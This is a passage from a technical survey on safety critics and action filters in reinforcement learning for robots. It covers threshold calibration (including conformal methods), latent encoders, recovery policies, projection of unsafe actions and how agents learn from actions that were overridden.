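Underestimated risk on unseen actions is harder to spot, because the data contain no outcome to compare with the score. The problem is worst when another network, such as a backup actor, searches for low-scoring actions, because it favours those the critic wrongly scores as safe. Zhang and colleagues let the backup actor control the robot for part of some trajectories, so that its mistakes enter the data. On the humanoid they also penalise it for straying far from recorded actions. Ju and colleagues train several critics and rely on the more pessimistic ones. Disagreement among the critics is a useful warning, but critics trained on the same data can all underestimate the same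 risks. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters* (2025) describes how filters that work from camera images can also confidently classify risky, unfamiliar situations as safe, and it proposes treating high uncertainty as a hazard in itself.

The third fault develops as the policy improves. Failures become rare, so recent data consists almost entirely of safe transitions, and the critic becomes worse at identifying unsafe ones. Rescoring a fixed set of old failures reveals this, because their scores fall although the data is unchanged. Zhang and colleagues keep early unsafe transitions in a large buffer for this reason, and Low and Kumar mix old data into each retraining of their model.

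Whether old failures remain valid training data depends on the critic's target, so keeping them does not necessarily contradict SQRL, which trains its critic on a small buffer of recent behaviour. A reachability critic can reuse a transition from any policy, because the transition records only where an action led and the target assumes the safest behaviour from there. A fixed-horizon label also depends on the skill of the policy that was in control. If a clumsy early policy fell over from a certain posture, Ju and colleagues' unsafe buffer may keep that posture as an example of danger after the robot has learned to recover from it. The critic then refuses safe actions, and because no accident follows, the error is easy to miss. To find such errors, the designer has to run the current policy from these states in a simulator and count how often it fails.

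## Setting the threshold that separates admissible from refused actions

Even a well-trained safety critic scores some safe actions as riskier than some dangerous ones, so a filter that refuses actions scoring above a threshold will let some dangerous actions through (false acceptances), block some safe ones (false refusals), or both. Suppose a critic gives four dangerous actions the scores 0.03, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and four safe ones 0, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.02 stops every dangerous action but also blocks two safe ones. With a threshold of 0.15, the filter blocks no safe actions but lets one dangerous action through. No threshold avoids both errors, because the dangerous action at 0.03 scores lower than two of the safe ones. Moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other, so reducing both requires a better critic.

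The false acceptance rate is the share of dangerous actions that the filter accepts, and the false refusal rate is the share of safe actions that it refuses. Because the two rates have different denominators, they can be misleading about daily operation. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 proposed actions are dangerous, and the filter has a false acceptance rate of 2 per cent and a false refusal rate of 16 per cent. It accepts 2 dangerous actions and refuses 98, but it also refuses 1,584 safe ones. About 94 per cent of its refusals are therefore unnecessary, and an operator who sees the robot stop repeatedly will be tempted to raise the threshold.

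When outcomes depend partly on chance, a bad outcome does not prove that the filter made an error. If a gust tips the robot off a bridge after an action whose true risk was 0.001, a filter with a threshold of 0.02 was right to accept that action. The filter's error rates are easiest to measure in a deterministic simulator.

### A fixed threshold

The simplest method is to fix the threshold in advance. Srinivasan and colleagues tried two values in a simulated navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, where random noise disturbs the agent's movements. In repeated trials, the agent consistently took the long way round the pits with a threshold of 0.05 and crossed between them with a threshold of 0.2, so the threshold does control how much risk the agent takes. However, the experiment does not show that an agent with a threshold of 0.2 fails on at most a fifth of its trips,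 and a discounted score would not normally support that conclusion.

The same threshold can also produce different behaviour with different critics. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax overheated, which they defined as an average brightness above 0.75 in an infrared image. They used a threshold of 0.3 for every critic. One filter received infrared images while it ran. Another received only colour images, although its model had learned to reconstruct infrared images during training. Both lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but the colour-only filter was more cautious and less consistent. It lifted the pan at an average brightness of 0.52, with a spread of 0.21, compared with 0.70 and 0.07 for the infrared filter.

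Changing a fixed threshold later is easier for some critics than for others. SQRL's scores assume the threshold used in training, whereas a reachability critic's value, the smallest future margin under the safest behaviour, does not depend on it. If the designer demands an extra distance $m$ from the water, every margin falls by $m$, and so does the value:

$$\min\big\{g(s)-m,\ \max_{a'}Q(s',a')-m\big\} = \min\big\{g(s),\ \max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big\} - m.$$

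The safest route stays the same, so the designer can train the critic once and later raise the threshold from 0 to $m$ instead of retraining it. *AnySafe* (2025) proves that the two are equivalent when the value function is solved perfectly. A neural network's errors may be larger at the new boundary, so the designer still has to test the new threshold.

### A threshold that depends on past failures

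Bharadhwaj and colleagues recompute the threshold during training from the robot's recent record:

$$\varepsilon = (1-\gamma)\,(\chi - \hat{V}).$$

Here $\chi$ is the failure probability per episode that the designer allows, and $\hat{V}$ is the average number of failures per episode in the previous round of training. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\chi = 0.03$ and $\hat{V} = 0.01$, the threshold is $0.01 \times 0.02 = 0.0002$. More failures in one round make the filter stricter in the next round.

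The rule follows from the constraint that they place on each policy update,

$$\hat{V} + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\big] \le \chi,$$

where the advantage $A(s,a)$ is the risk of an action minus the policy's average risk in that state. Average risk is never negative, so the advantage is at most $Q(s,a)$. If every action that the robot carries out has $Q(s,a) \le \varepsilon$, the second term is at most $\chi - \hat{V}$, and the constraint holds. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 here, is roughly the number of steps that count under the discount. In effect, the rule gives each step a hundredth of the unused budget.

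A threshold of 0.0002 on $Q(s,a)$ is very strict, because $Q(s,a)$ covers every failure until the end of the episode, not just one at the next step. Suppose the safest action in some state has a risk of 0.001. Its advantage is zero or negative, so it does not contribute to violating the constraint, but the filter refuses it.

When the past failure rate exceeds $\chi$, the threshold becomes negative. For example, a past rate of 0.05 gives −0.0002. No action can pass, because the critic's score is a probability and cannot be below zero. The algorithm draws up to 100 actions from the policy and, if none passes, carries out the one with the lowest score. The critic then only ranks actions, and the exact threshold no longer matters. Nearly the same happens in the first round, because the algorithm starts with $\hat{V} = \chi$, which makes the threshold 0.

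The estimate of the past failure rate is also noisy. If a round has 50 episodes, the threshold for the next round is 0.0003 after no failures, 0.0001 after one and −0.0001 after two. One additional failure can therefore make the filter refuse every action.

### Conformal calibration

Neither method tells the designer what share of dangerous actions will get through. Conformal calibration starts from that share and works back to the threshold, using hazards, which are recorded actions known to have been dangerous. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, applied it to a score that rises with danger:

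1. Train the critic and make no further changes to it.
2. Collect $n$ hazards that played no part in the training. Mootz and colleagues had 598.
3. Choose a level $\eta$, the highest acceptable false acceptance rate. Theirs was 0.02.
4. Multiply $\eta$ by $n+1$ and round down. Here $0.02 \times 599 = 11.98$, which gives 11.
5. Sort the hazards' scores from lowest to highest and use the 11th as the threshold. Refuse every action that scores as high or higher.

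The filter accepts a new hazard only if its score is below the 11th smallest recorded score, which puts it among the 11 lowest of all 599 scores, including its own. If the new hazard is no different in kind from the recorded ones, it is equally likely to have any of the 599 ranks, so the probability of a false acceptance is at most $11/599$, or about 1.8 per cent. This bound depends only on the order of the scores, so it holds whatever the scores mean and however good the critic is, even if the scores are discounted or distorted by balanced training batches.

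The argument does require the 599 hazards to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change their joint probabilities. Independent draws from a single distribution meet this condition, but successive steps of one trajectory usually don't, because a robot sliding towards the river produces many similar hazards in a row. Mootz and colleagues therefore took one hazard from each episode. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) likewise uses only one random state from each trajectory. It also collects those trajectories with a filter switched on, which makes them more like the situations the finished system will meet.

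A strict level $\eta$ requires many hazards, each of which may be an accident on a real robot. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the minimum number as $(1-\eta)/\eta$, which is 49 for a level of 0.02 and 999 for a level of 0.001. With fewer hazards, step 4 gives 0, and the only filter that meets the bound refuses every action.

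The bound is an average over calibration sets. If an engineer repeatedly collected 598 hazards, set a threshold and tested it on one new hazard, at most 2 per cent of the tests would be false acceptances in the long run. But an engineer usually calibrates once, and the true false acceptance rate for that set may be higher or lower. Lindemann and colleagues give the distribution of this rate, which is a beta distribution when the scores are continuous. For 598 hazards and a level of 0.02, the rate has a mean of 1.8 per cent and a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points, and it exceeds 2 per cent for about 35 per cent of calibration sets.

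A stricter variant controls this second source of chance too. The engineer chooses a confidence, such as 90 per cent, that the particular threshold meets the level. The simplest formula that Lindemann and colleagues quote lowers the level by $\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)/2n}$, where $n$ is the number of hazards and $\beta = 0.1$ for 90 per cent confidence. For 598 hazards the correction is 0.044, which exceeds the level of 0.02 itself, and the formula needs roughly 3,000 hazards to give a usable threshold. An exact calculation with the beta distribution is much less conservative and, for the same 598 hazards, moves the threshold from the 11th smallest score to the 8th.

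In both versions, the bound applies to a single hazard, and a robot that meets many hazards is more likely to accept at least one. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) instead adapt the threshold during deployment, which bounds a long-run average.

A second experiment by Kim and colleagues illustrates that calibration does not limit false refusals. Their robot arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and the filter had to prevent spills. A colour camera can show rice on the table but not whether the bottle is full, so they also tested a model with a touch sensor on the gripper. Before calibration, the camera-only model gave more than half of the motions that caused a spill a failure probability below 0.2, while the model with touch did so for only one. A fixed threshold of 0.2 would therefore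 have been reasonable for the model with touch but useless for the camera-only model.

Calibrating both filters on 50 recorded spills at a level of 0.12 gave thresholds of 0.02 for the camera alone and 0.24 with touch. In new trials, each filter allowed 14 per cent of the pours from full bottles, close to the target given the small sample. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the camera-only filter allowed 18 per cent of the motions and the filter with touch allowed 60 per cent. Calibration made the camera-only model, the poorer of the two, equally safe by making it refuse most motions, even harmless ones.

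### How the critic's input affects false refusals

Mootz and colleagues studied this drawback in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball through a U-shaped corridor towards a goal. In each episode, a block stands in a random place. The planner uses a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what will happen next. An encoder compresses two camera images and the ball's position and speed into a list of numbers called a latent, and the world model predicts future latents. The block appears only in the images, so a filter that works from the latent can react to the block only if the encoder has kept information about it.

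Each action consists of five pushes, and if the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes instead. An action is a hazard if the ball touches the block or a wall during the pushes or while braking afterwards. The data came from 3,000 episodes of 60 random actions each, and 16.8 per cent of the actions were hazards. Separate episodes were used for training, choosing settings, calibration and testing.

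The safety labels can be used in three ways. The first design trains the world model without them, then trains a classifier to predict hazards from the finished planner latent. The second trains the world model to predict the labels as well, so the planner and the filter share a jointly trained latent. The third trains the world model without the labels and uses them to train a separate encoder for the filter, whose latent has only 20 numbers, compared with 192 in the other designs. Mootz and colleagues put the same kind of small classifier on each latent and calibrated it at a level of 0.02.

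| Filter works from | Safe actions refused | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached | Episodes ending in a contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner latent | 30% | 1.8% | 15% | 39% | 4% |
| Jointly trained latent | 32% | 2.1% | 12% | 32% | 1% |
| Separate safety latent | 16% | 2.1% | 3% | 72% | 7% |
| No filter | – | – | – | 72% | 48% |

The first three columns of results describe recorded random actions, and the last two describe runs with the planner in control. The share of goals counts only the 109 of 150 episodes in which the block did not cut the ball off from the goal.

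All three filters accepted about 2 per cent of hazards, as intended, but the one with its own encoder refused about half as many safe actions as the other two. This gap is too large to be due to chance in which hazards were drawn for calibration. Over 200 such draws, the middle 80 per cent of refusal rates for safe actions ran from 14 to 18 per cent for the separate encoder and from 26 to 34 per cent for the planner latent. The difference between the planner latent and the jointly trained one is well within this variation.

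With the planner running, the ball reached as many goals with the separate encoder's filter as with no filter. The other two filters stopped the ball short of the goal in more than 60 per cent of the episodes with a reachable goal, which partly explains why they also had fewer contacts. An operator who cared only about contacts could prefer the jointly trained filter, whose contact rate was 1 per cent, but the ball would seldom reach the goal.

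The planner-latent filter accepted 15 per cent of the hazards caused by the block, although it accepted fewer than 2 per cent of hazards overall. Calibration bounds the average acceptance rate over all hazards, so a filter can meet the bound by rarely accepting wall hazards, even if it often accepts block hazards. To see what information each latent had kept, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, chosen so that the same action was a hazard in one scene and safe in the other. The planner-latent filter treated both scenes the same in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in the other 116. The separate encoder's filter distinguished the two scenes in 86 per cent of pairs. Changing the threshold cannot fix the planner-latent filter, because it gives the two scenes practically identical scores.

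A measure called overlap estimates this kind of loss without training a classifier. Mootz and colleagues sort the latents into 100 groups of similar ones and the actions into 9 groups, and call each combination a cell. Suppose a cell contains nine safe transitions and one hazard. A filter that makes a single decision per cell can refuse the hazard only by refusing the nine safe transitions as well. With $a_j$ safe transitions and $b_j$ hazards in cell $j$, the overlap is

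$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j},$$

the share of safe transitions that have a hazard in their cell. Any such filter that accepts none of the recorded hazards must refuse at least this share. The bound is exact, because refusing just the cells that contain a hazard achieves it.

The overlap was 0.96 to 0.97 for the planner latent, 0.94 to 0.96 for the jointly trained one and 0.44 to 0.46 for the separate one. These figures do not predict how often the calibrated filters refuse safe actions, because the classifiers can separate transitions within a cell and may accept 2 per cent of hazards. The planner-latent filter, for example, refused 30 per cent of safe actions rather than 96. The overlap also depends on cell size. For the separate latent, it was above 0.5 with 50 groups of latents and 0.37 with 200. The overlap is useful for ranking encoders at the same resolution before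 building filters on them.

The choice of encoder matters most at strict levels. When Mootz and colleagues tightened the level to 0.002, the planner-latent filter refused 67 per cent of safe actions and the filter with a separate encoder refused 28 per cent. At a level of 0.2, which tolerates one false acceptance in five, all three filters refused about 4 per cent, so a second encoder brought no benefit.

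These results come from one environment and one world model. The separate encoder was a convolutional network and the other two were transformers, so part of its advantage may come from the architecture rather than from where the labels entered. Mootz and colleagues trained the planner latent and the jointly trained latent only once each. Most importantly, they calibrated on random actions. A planner heads for the goal, and the hazards it proposes may be harder to detect than random ones. The 2 per cent bound does not cover these planner-proposed hazards, and Mootz and colleagues leave that extension to future work.

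### Classifiers without a value function

An admissibility classifier can compare each proposed action with past ones instead of applying a threshold to a value function. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach with a method called ADVICE. The agent first explores without protection, by default for 1,000 episodes. ADVICE labels a state-action pair unsafe if the next state is a failure that ends the episode, and safe if the pair is the first of an episode or leads directly to the goal. All other pairs count as inconclusive and are not used in training.

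A contrastive autoencoder then learns from these examples. An autoencoder is a network trained to compress its input to a few numbers and reconstruct the input from them. The contrastive part of the loss pulls examples with the same label together in the compressed space and pushes examples with different labels at least a set distance apart. When the agent proposes an action, ADVICE compresses it together with the state and finds the five nearest examples. It accepts the action if at least $K$ of them are safe, where $K$ is 4 by default.

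The number $K$ acts as the threshold, and ADVICE adjusts it to recent failures. It compares the share of failed episodes among the last 3 with the share among the last 25, and raises $K$ by one if the recent share is more than one standard deviation higher. If 5 of the last 25 episodes ended in a collision, the long-run share is 0.2 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8} = 0.4$, so two collisions in the last three episodes are enough to raise $K$. A good recent record lowers $K$ again, but never below 3. Like the rule of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, this makes the filter stricter after failures, but it reacts to a rise in the failure rate instead of enforcing a budget, so a robot that fails at a steady high rate does not trigger it.

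When ADVICE refuses an action, it tests a grid of alternatives and picks the accepted one with the highest expected return. If it accepts none of them, it carries out the original action, whereas SQRL and the conservative critic fall back on the action with the lowest estimated risk.

Bethell and colleagues tested ADVICE on a simulated car that had to reach goals, circle in a zone or press buttons without hitting obstacles. They report that ADVICE had about half as many safety violations as the competing methods and reached a similar number of goals. Those methods included the conservative safety critic and two that use Lagrange multipliers. The main plots start after the 1,000 unprotected episodes. With ADVICE, the car earned less reward because it took longer routes, but doubling the episode length closed most of that gap.

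ADVICE labels an action unsafe only if it is the last one before a collision, which is a weakness. If a car needs ten steps to brake, ADVICE labels the action that made the crash inevitable as inconclusive, and can refuse a similar action only if it resembles one labelled unsafe. The method suits slow vehicles that can stop or turn at the last moment.

Control admissibility models, the functions $\phi(s,a)$ that Yu and colleagues train for crowds of robots, also learn from transitions labelled safe or unsafe, but the training algorithm extends the unsafe labels backwards in time. It first labels as inadmissible only the transitions that lead straight into a collision. After each episode, it also labels a transition inadmissible if the next one on the trajectory is inadmissible and no action available in the state between them scores at least 0. The label moves back until it reaches a state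 where some action would still have avoided the collision. The check uses the current model's scores, so an error in the model can stop the label too early or carry it too far.

The threshold of a control admissibility model is always 0, and the designer sets the degree of caution in the training loss instead:

$$\text{safe: } \max\{0,\ m_1 - \phi(s,a)\}, \qquad \text{unsafe: } \max\{0,\ m_2 + \phi(s,a)\}.$$

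In their robot-arm task, Yu and colleagues set the margins to $m_1 = 0$ and $m_2 = 0.1$, so a safe example incurs no loss once its score reaches 0, while an unsafe one must score below −0.1. This buffer makes false acceptance less likely but does not guarantee a particular rate. A third loss term penalises scores that fall too quickly between consecutive safe steps, so that a robot moving towards danger approaches the boundary gradually.

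The relabelling is deliberately optimistic early on. A moderately initialised model usually finds some action that it scores above 0, so it rarely marks earlier transitions as inadmissible. Yu and colleagues want this because a model that refused nearly everything would prevent exploration. Bharadhwaj and colleagues do the opposite and train their critic to overestimate risk. Optimism is acceptable in a simulator, where early collisions do no damage, but much less so on a physical robot.

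Conformal calibration can work with either classifier because it requires only a score and held-out hazards. It suits $\phi$ well because $\phi$ varies continuously. ADVICE's count of safe neighbours has only six possible values, so many hazards would have the same score and the designer could choose among only a few false acceptance rates.

Calibration would not have helped with the failures that Yu and colleagues found in their densest drone test, with 512 drones. For several steps before a collision, all the scores were negative. The classifier was right to refuse the actions, but the drones could not coordinate, and each drone's least bad action was not enough to avoid the crash.

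## Acting and learning through the filter

When a filter rejects an action, the robot still needs a command for its motors. The humanoid that Zhang and colleagues control needs a new command every 20 milliseconds, and it cannot simply stop mid-stride. The replacement can be another sampled action, a recovery action, or a corrected version of the rejected one. In each case, the agent receives a reward for an action it did not propose, which can ruin its training if the algorithm records it incorrectly.

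### Drawing again from the same policy

If the robot has only a few possible actions, the filter can mask the refused ones. It sets their probabilities to zero and scales up the rest until they sum to 1. Suppose the policy at the river bank chooses the bridge with probability 0.5, the detour with 0.3 and waiting with 0.2. With the bridge masked, the detour has probability 0.6 and waiting 0.4. Srinivasan and colleagues define the filtered policy in SQRL this way:

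$$\bar\pi(a\mid s) \propto \begin{cases} \pi(a\mid s) & \text{if } Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) \le \varepsilon,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Steering and motor commands vary continuously, so the filter cannot score them all. SQRL therefore approximates the mask. It draws $k$ actions from the policy, drops those that score above the threshold and picks one of the rest at random, giving more weight to those the policy makes more likely.

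Bharadhwaj and colleagues also resample, drawing up to 100 actions, but their implementation carries out the accepted action with the lowest estimated risk, so the critic's ranking replaces the policy's preferences. If driving at normal speed has an estimated risk of 0.002 and creeping forward has one of 0.001, the robot creeps forward, even when the threshold would allow both.

Resampling needs no extra training, and a graphics processor can score all the draws at once. It works well only if the policy often proposes acceptable actions. If each draw passes with probability $p$, all $k$ draws fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. With $p = 0.05$, ten draws all fail 60 per cent of the time, and 100 draws all fail 0.6 per cent of the time. With $p = 0.01$, even 100 draws all fail 37 per cent of the time. A deterministic policy gains nothing from resampling, because every draw is the same.

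If none of the sampled actions passes the filter, the agent takes the least risky of them. That action may still be unsafe, because a policy that steers firmly towards the water may produce no samples that steer away from it. Srinivasan and colleagues observed that fallback actions typically steadied the robot but limited the reward it could earn in the rest of the episode.

### Handing over to a recovery policy

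Recovery RL, the method of Thananjeyan and colleagues, trains a task policy only to earn reward and a recovery policy only to reduce risk. The critic and the recovery policy first train on recorded failures, which need not show the task. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues collected them by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. At each time step, the algorithm then does the following:

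1. The task policy proposes an action, and the critic scores it.
2. If the score is at or below the threshold, the robot carries out the proposal. Otherwise, the recovery policy chooses an action and the robot carries out that one.
3. The algorithm stores the proposed action, the reward and the next state in a buffer for the task policy.
4. It stores the executed action, the failure indicator and the next state in another buffer for the critic and the recovery policy.
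5. All three networks learn from their own buffers.

The task policy regains control as soon as one of its proposals passes the filter. The algorithm never compares the recovery action with the threshold, so the recovery policy continues to act even when every possible action is too risky.

Thananjeyan and colleagues built the recovery policy in two ways. One is a network trained with the critic's gradient to output low-risk actions. It takes less computation because it needs only one pass through the network at run time. The other learns a model of the robot's surroundings and plans ahead at every step, favouring plans that the critic scores as low-risk. Both versions worked well in simulated navigation, but the planning version did much better in a task where a robot arm had to pull a block out of a group without toppling any. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning compensates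 for errors in the critic.

In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a failure occurred. The gate had therefore detected the danger, but the recovery policy could not escape it. A stricter threshold might have given the recovery policy more time, but it would also have refused more actions. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the same signal could be used to call a human supervisor in tasks where a recovery policy is hard to learn.

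### Moving to the nearest accepted action

A recovery policy discards the whole proposal, even if it needed only a small change. If the delivery robot proposes to drive at 1.2 metres per second and the safe limit is 1, slowing down slightly is better than turning back. Projection replaces the proposed action $a$ with the nearest accepted action:

$$\tilde a = \arg\min_{b}\ \|b-a\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q_{\text{safe}}(s,b) \le \varepsilon.$$

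If the critic is a neural network, solving this exactly requires a search at every time step. A linear approximation reduces it to one line of arithmetic. Let $g$ be the slope of the risk at the proposed action, which states how much the risk changes with each part of the action. If the risk were exactly linear, the nearest accepted action would be

$$\tilde a = a - \frac{\max\{0,\ Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)-\varepsilon\}}{\|g\|^2}\, g.$$

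Suppose the proposed action has a risk of 0.06, the threshold is 0.02, and the risk rises by 0.2 for each additional metre per second but does not depend on steering. The formula then lowers the speed by 0.2 metres per second and does not change the steering.

In 2018, Gal Dalal and colleagues used this idea in a safety layer added to the end of a policy network. They fitted a linear model of how an action changes a safety signal, such as the distance to a wall, at the next time step. If at most one limit is binding at a time, the correction has the same simple form as above. The layer is fast, but it predicts only one step ahead, so it corrects the action too late on the wet ramp.

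Ju and colleagues keep the simple formula but apply it to their critic that looks $H$ steps ahead. Their score $h$ rises with safety, and a margin $m$ marks the boundary. An acceptable action must satisfy

$$h_{t+1} - m \ \ge\ (1-\eta)\,(h_t - m),$$

where $\eta$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\eta = 0.1$, a robot whose score is 2 above the margin must still be at least 1.8 above it after the next step, so it can approach the boundary only gradually. If its score is already below the margin, the same condition requires it to make up at least a tenth of the deficit.

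To find the correction, Ju and colleagues take the slope $g$ of the next score with respect to the action. They can compute this slope through a differentiable simulator or directly from a critic that takes both the state and the action as input. The simulator gives accurate slopes only if it matches the real robot, and the state-action critic generalised better when conditions changed. If the proposed action misses the required score by $d$, the filter carries out

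$$\tilde a = a + \frac{d}{\|g\|^2 + \sigma^2/\lambda}\, g.$$

$\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores from several critics, and $\lambda$ is a penalty for not meeting the requirement in full. Under the linear approximation, the correction makes up the whole shortfall if the critics agree completely, but only half of it if $\sigma^2/\lambda$ equals $\|g\|^2$.

The filter therefore corrects less when the critics disagree, which may be in unfamiliar situations where the robot most needs help. Ju and colleagues partly offset this by using the scores of the more pessimistic critics. The extra term also prevents extreme corrections. Without it, a shortfall of 0.4 and a slope of 0.01 would change the action by 40 units, far beyond the range where a linear approximation is reliable. A projection filter follows the critic's slope, so the distorted slopes that Bethell and colleagues found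 in conservative critics are a problem for it.

The formula returns an action even if no safe one exists. That action may exceed the motors' limits, or its true score may be much worse than the linear estimate.

### Training a network to make the correction

A slope describes the critic only near the proposed action, which may not be enough for a humanoid with 29 joints. In FAITH, Zhang and colleagues train a filter network to output the correction directly. Their critic's value $Q$ is positive when it predicts harm, and the network's loss is

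$$L = \|\tilde a-a\|^2 + \lambda \max\{0,\ Q(s,\tilde a)+\delta\},$$

where $\delta$ is a safety buffer. The first term keeps the correction small, and the second penalises predicted harm. The network starts out changing almost nothing, and $\lambda$ grows during training so that safety takes priority. The training proposals include random actions as well as recorded ones, which teaches the network to correct actions that the current policy would not propose.

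At run time, the filter needs only one pass through the network. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a search that, whenever the critic rejected the proposed action, sampled 1,025 actions and chose the nearest acceptable one. The search was 18 times slower. On a simulated driving task, all episodes were safe with the network, compared with 96.9 per cent with the search.

The same loss tells the network what to do when no action is acceptable. The second term is then positive for every action, and the loss weighs predicted harm against distance from the proposal. Let $a_Q$ be the action with the least predicted harm. An action $\tilde a$ that minimises the loss cannot have a higher loss than $a_Q$, so

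$$Q(s,\tilde a) - Q(s,a_Q) \ \le\ \frac{\|a_Q-a\|^2}{\lambda}.$$

If no two actions are more than 2 units apart and $\lambda = 100$, the chosen action's predicted harm is at most 0.04 above the minimum. A trained network only approximates this minimiser, and the bound applies to predicted harm, not actual harm. The weight $\lambda$ also has to be large enough. In a test with a mass moving along a line, cutting the maximum $\lambda$ to a quarter of its original value lowered the share of safe episodes from 100 per cent to almost zero.

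Zhang and colleagues tested the hopeless case by pushing a simulated humanoid near a protected region, which could represent the space around a person. After a strong push, FAITH made the robot fall away from the region instead of keeping its balance. In the episodes where every tested method failed to keep the robot out, it intruded by 0.153 on average with FAITH and by 0.165 with the best alternative. This difference is small relative to the standard deviation of 0.184 between FAITH's episodes. In the hardware demonstration, the two boxes stood in for a person, and Zhang and colleagues report no failure statistics for the physical robot.

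| Method | Replacement for a refused action | What it needs besides the critic | Work at run time | If no action is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQRL (Srinivasan and colleagues) | An accepted draw, weighted by the policy's preference | A policy with randomness | Scoring $k$ draws | Least risky draw |
| Conservative critic (Bharadhwaj and colleagues) | The least risky accepted draw | A policy with randomness | Scoring up to 100 draws | Least risky draw |
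| Recovery RL (Thananjeyan and colleagues) | The recovery policy's action | A recovery policy and recorded failures | One network pass or a planning search | Recovery policy stays in control |
| Receding-horizon shield (Ju and colleagues) | A correction along the critic's slope | Several critics with reliable slopes | Computing slopes, then a formula | A correction that may be insufficient |
| FAITH (Zhang and colleagues) | A learned correction | A filter network | One pass through the filter | Approximately the least predicted harm |

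### What the agent learns from an overridden action

Suppose the delivery robot's policy proposes the bridge, the filter blocks it, and the robot waits on the bank for one step instead. Waiting earns a reward of −1 and leaves the robot where it was. The reward critic currently gives the bridge a value of 10 and the detour a value of 6, and the discount factor is 0.99.

If the algorithm stores the executed action, it updates the value of waiting to $-1 + 0.99 \times 10 = 8.9$, which still assumes that the robot will cross the bridge next. The bridge keeps its value of 10 because no stored transition contradicts it. The policy therefore proposes the bridge again, and the robot can remain on the bank indefinitely.

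If the algorithm stores the proposed action, the same reward and next state count as the result of choosing the bridge. The bridge's value falls to 8.9, and with three more updates to 7.8, 6.7 and 5.7. The detour, at 6, is now the better choice, and the robot sets off. (This assumes that each update moves the value all the way to its target. Real algorithms take smaller steps.)

Thananjeyan and colleagues call this relabelling. It treats the filter as part of the environment, so proposing the bridge is an action that makes the robot wait. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the task policy. In their ablation, Recovery RL rarely completed the block task when only relabelling was removed.

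The safety critic must be trained on the executed action. If its buffer recorded a proposed bridge crossing as "no failure" every time the robot waited instead, the critic would learn that the bridge is safe, and the filter would eventually let the robot cross. Recovery RL therefore uses two buffers. Ju and colleagues store both the proposed and the executed action in each record. Bharadhwaj and colleagues store only the executed action, which is also sampled from the policy. Their reward data contain no outcomes for refused proposals, so the constraint in the policy's objective has to discourage such proposals.

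Relabelled records can become outdated as the filter changes. If the critic later accepts the bridge, an old record that pairs the bridge with waiting is wrong, but an off-policy algorithm may still train on it. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by training the task policy only on recent experience and holding the filter fixed during each policy update. When they tested a policy that did not train through the filter, the average return on the driving task fell from 19.2 to 9.0, and the share of safe episodes from 100 to 98.4 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the policy proposed more unsafe actions, which filled the replay buffer and made a good filter harder to learn.

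### A filter in the environment or in the policy

Designers who use projection have an alternative to relabelling. The correction is usually differentiable, so training can treat it as the last layer of the policy and calculate how a change in the proposed action would change the executed one. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

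The difference is easiest to see for a deterministic policy $\pi_\theta(s)$ with parameters $\theta$. Training adjusts the parameters along a gradient, which gives the direction in which the expected return rises fastest. For a single state, the two gradients are

$$\text{filter in the environment:}\quad \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\ \nabla_a Q(s,a),$$

$$\text{filter in the policy:}\quad \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\ \nabla_a \tilde a\ \nabla_{\tilde a} Q(s,\tilde a).$$

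When the filter is part of the environment, the reward critic $Q$ evaluates proposed actions and has to learn the filter's effect from data. When the filter is part of the policy, $Q$ evaluates executed actions, and the extra factor $\nabla_a\tilde a$ in the policy gradient accounts for the filter's correction.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that both arrangements have the same best achievable return, assuming that the set of safe actions in each state is convex. A convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points, which guarantees a single nearest safe action. They also prove that some algorithms make identical updates in both arrangements. These algorithms use a stochastic policy and learn a value for each state, not for each action. Their updates match because the state's value is the same wherever the designer places the filter, and both versions adjust the probability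 of the proposed action. The choice of arrangement matters for algorithms such as TD3, which combines a deterministic policy with a critic that scores actions.

### Action aliasing

Projection maps many unsafe proposals to the same safe action, which Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. Suppose the delivery robot may drive at up to 1 metre per second, and the best speed is 0.6 because a corner is coming up. Projection reduces proposals of 1.5 and 3 metres per second with the same steering angle to 1 metre per second, so both lead to the same next state and earn the same reward.

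If the filter is part of the environment, an exact reward critic gives both proposals the same value. Above the limit, the critic's slope with respect to proposed speed is zero, so it provides no training signal towards slower proposals. The policy can keep proposing 1.5 while the robot drives at 1.

If the filter is in the policy, the critic evaluates the executed speed of 1 and its slope correctly favours slowing down. But the projection formula removes this information. With steering first and speed second, the extra factor is

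$$\nabla_a\tilde a = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

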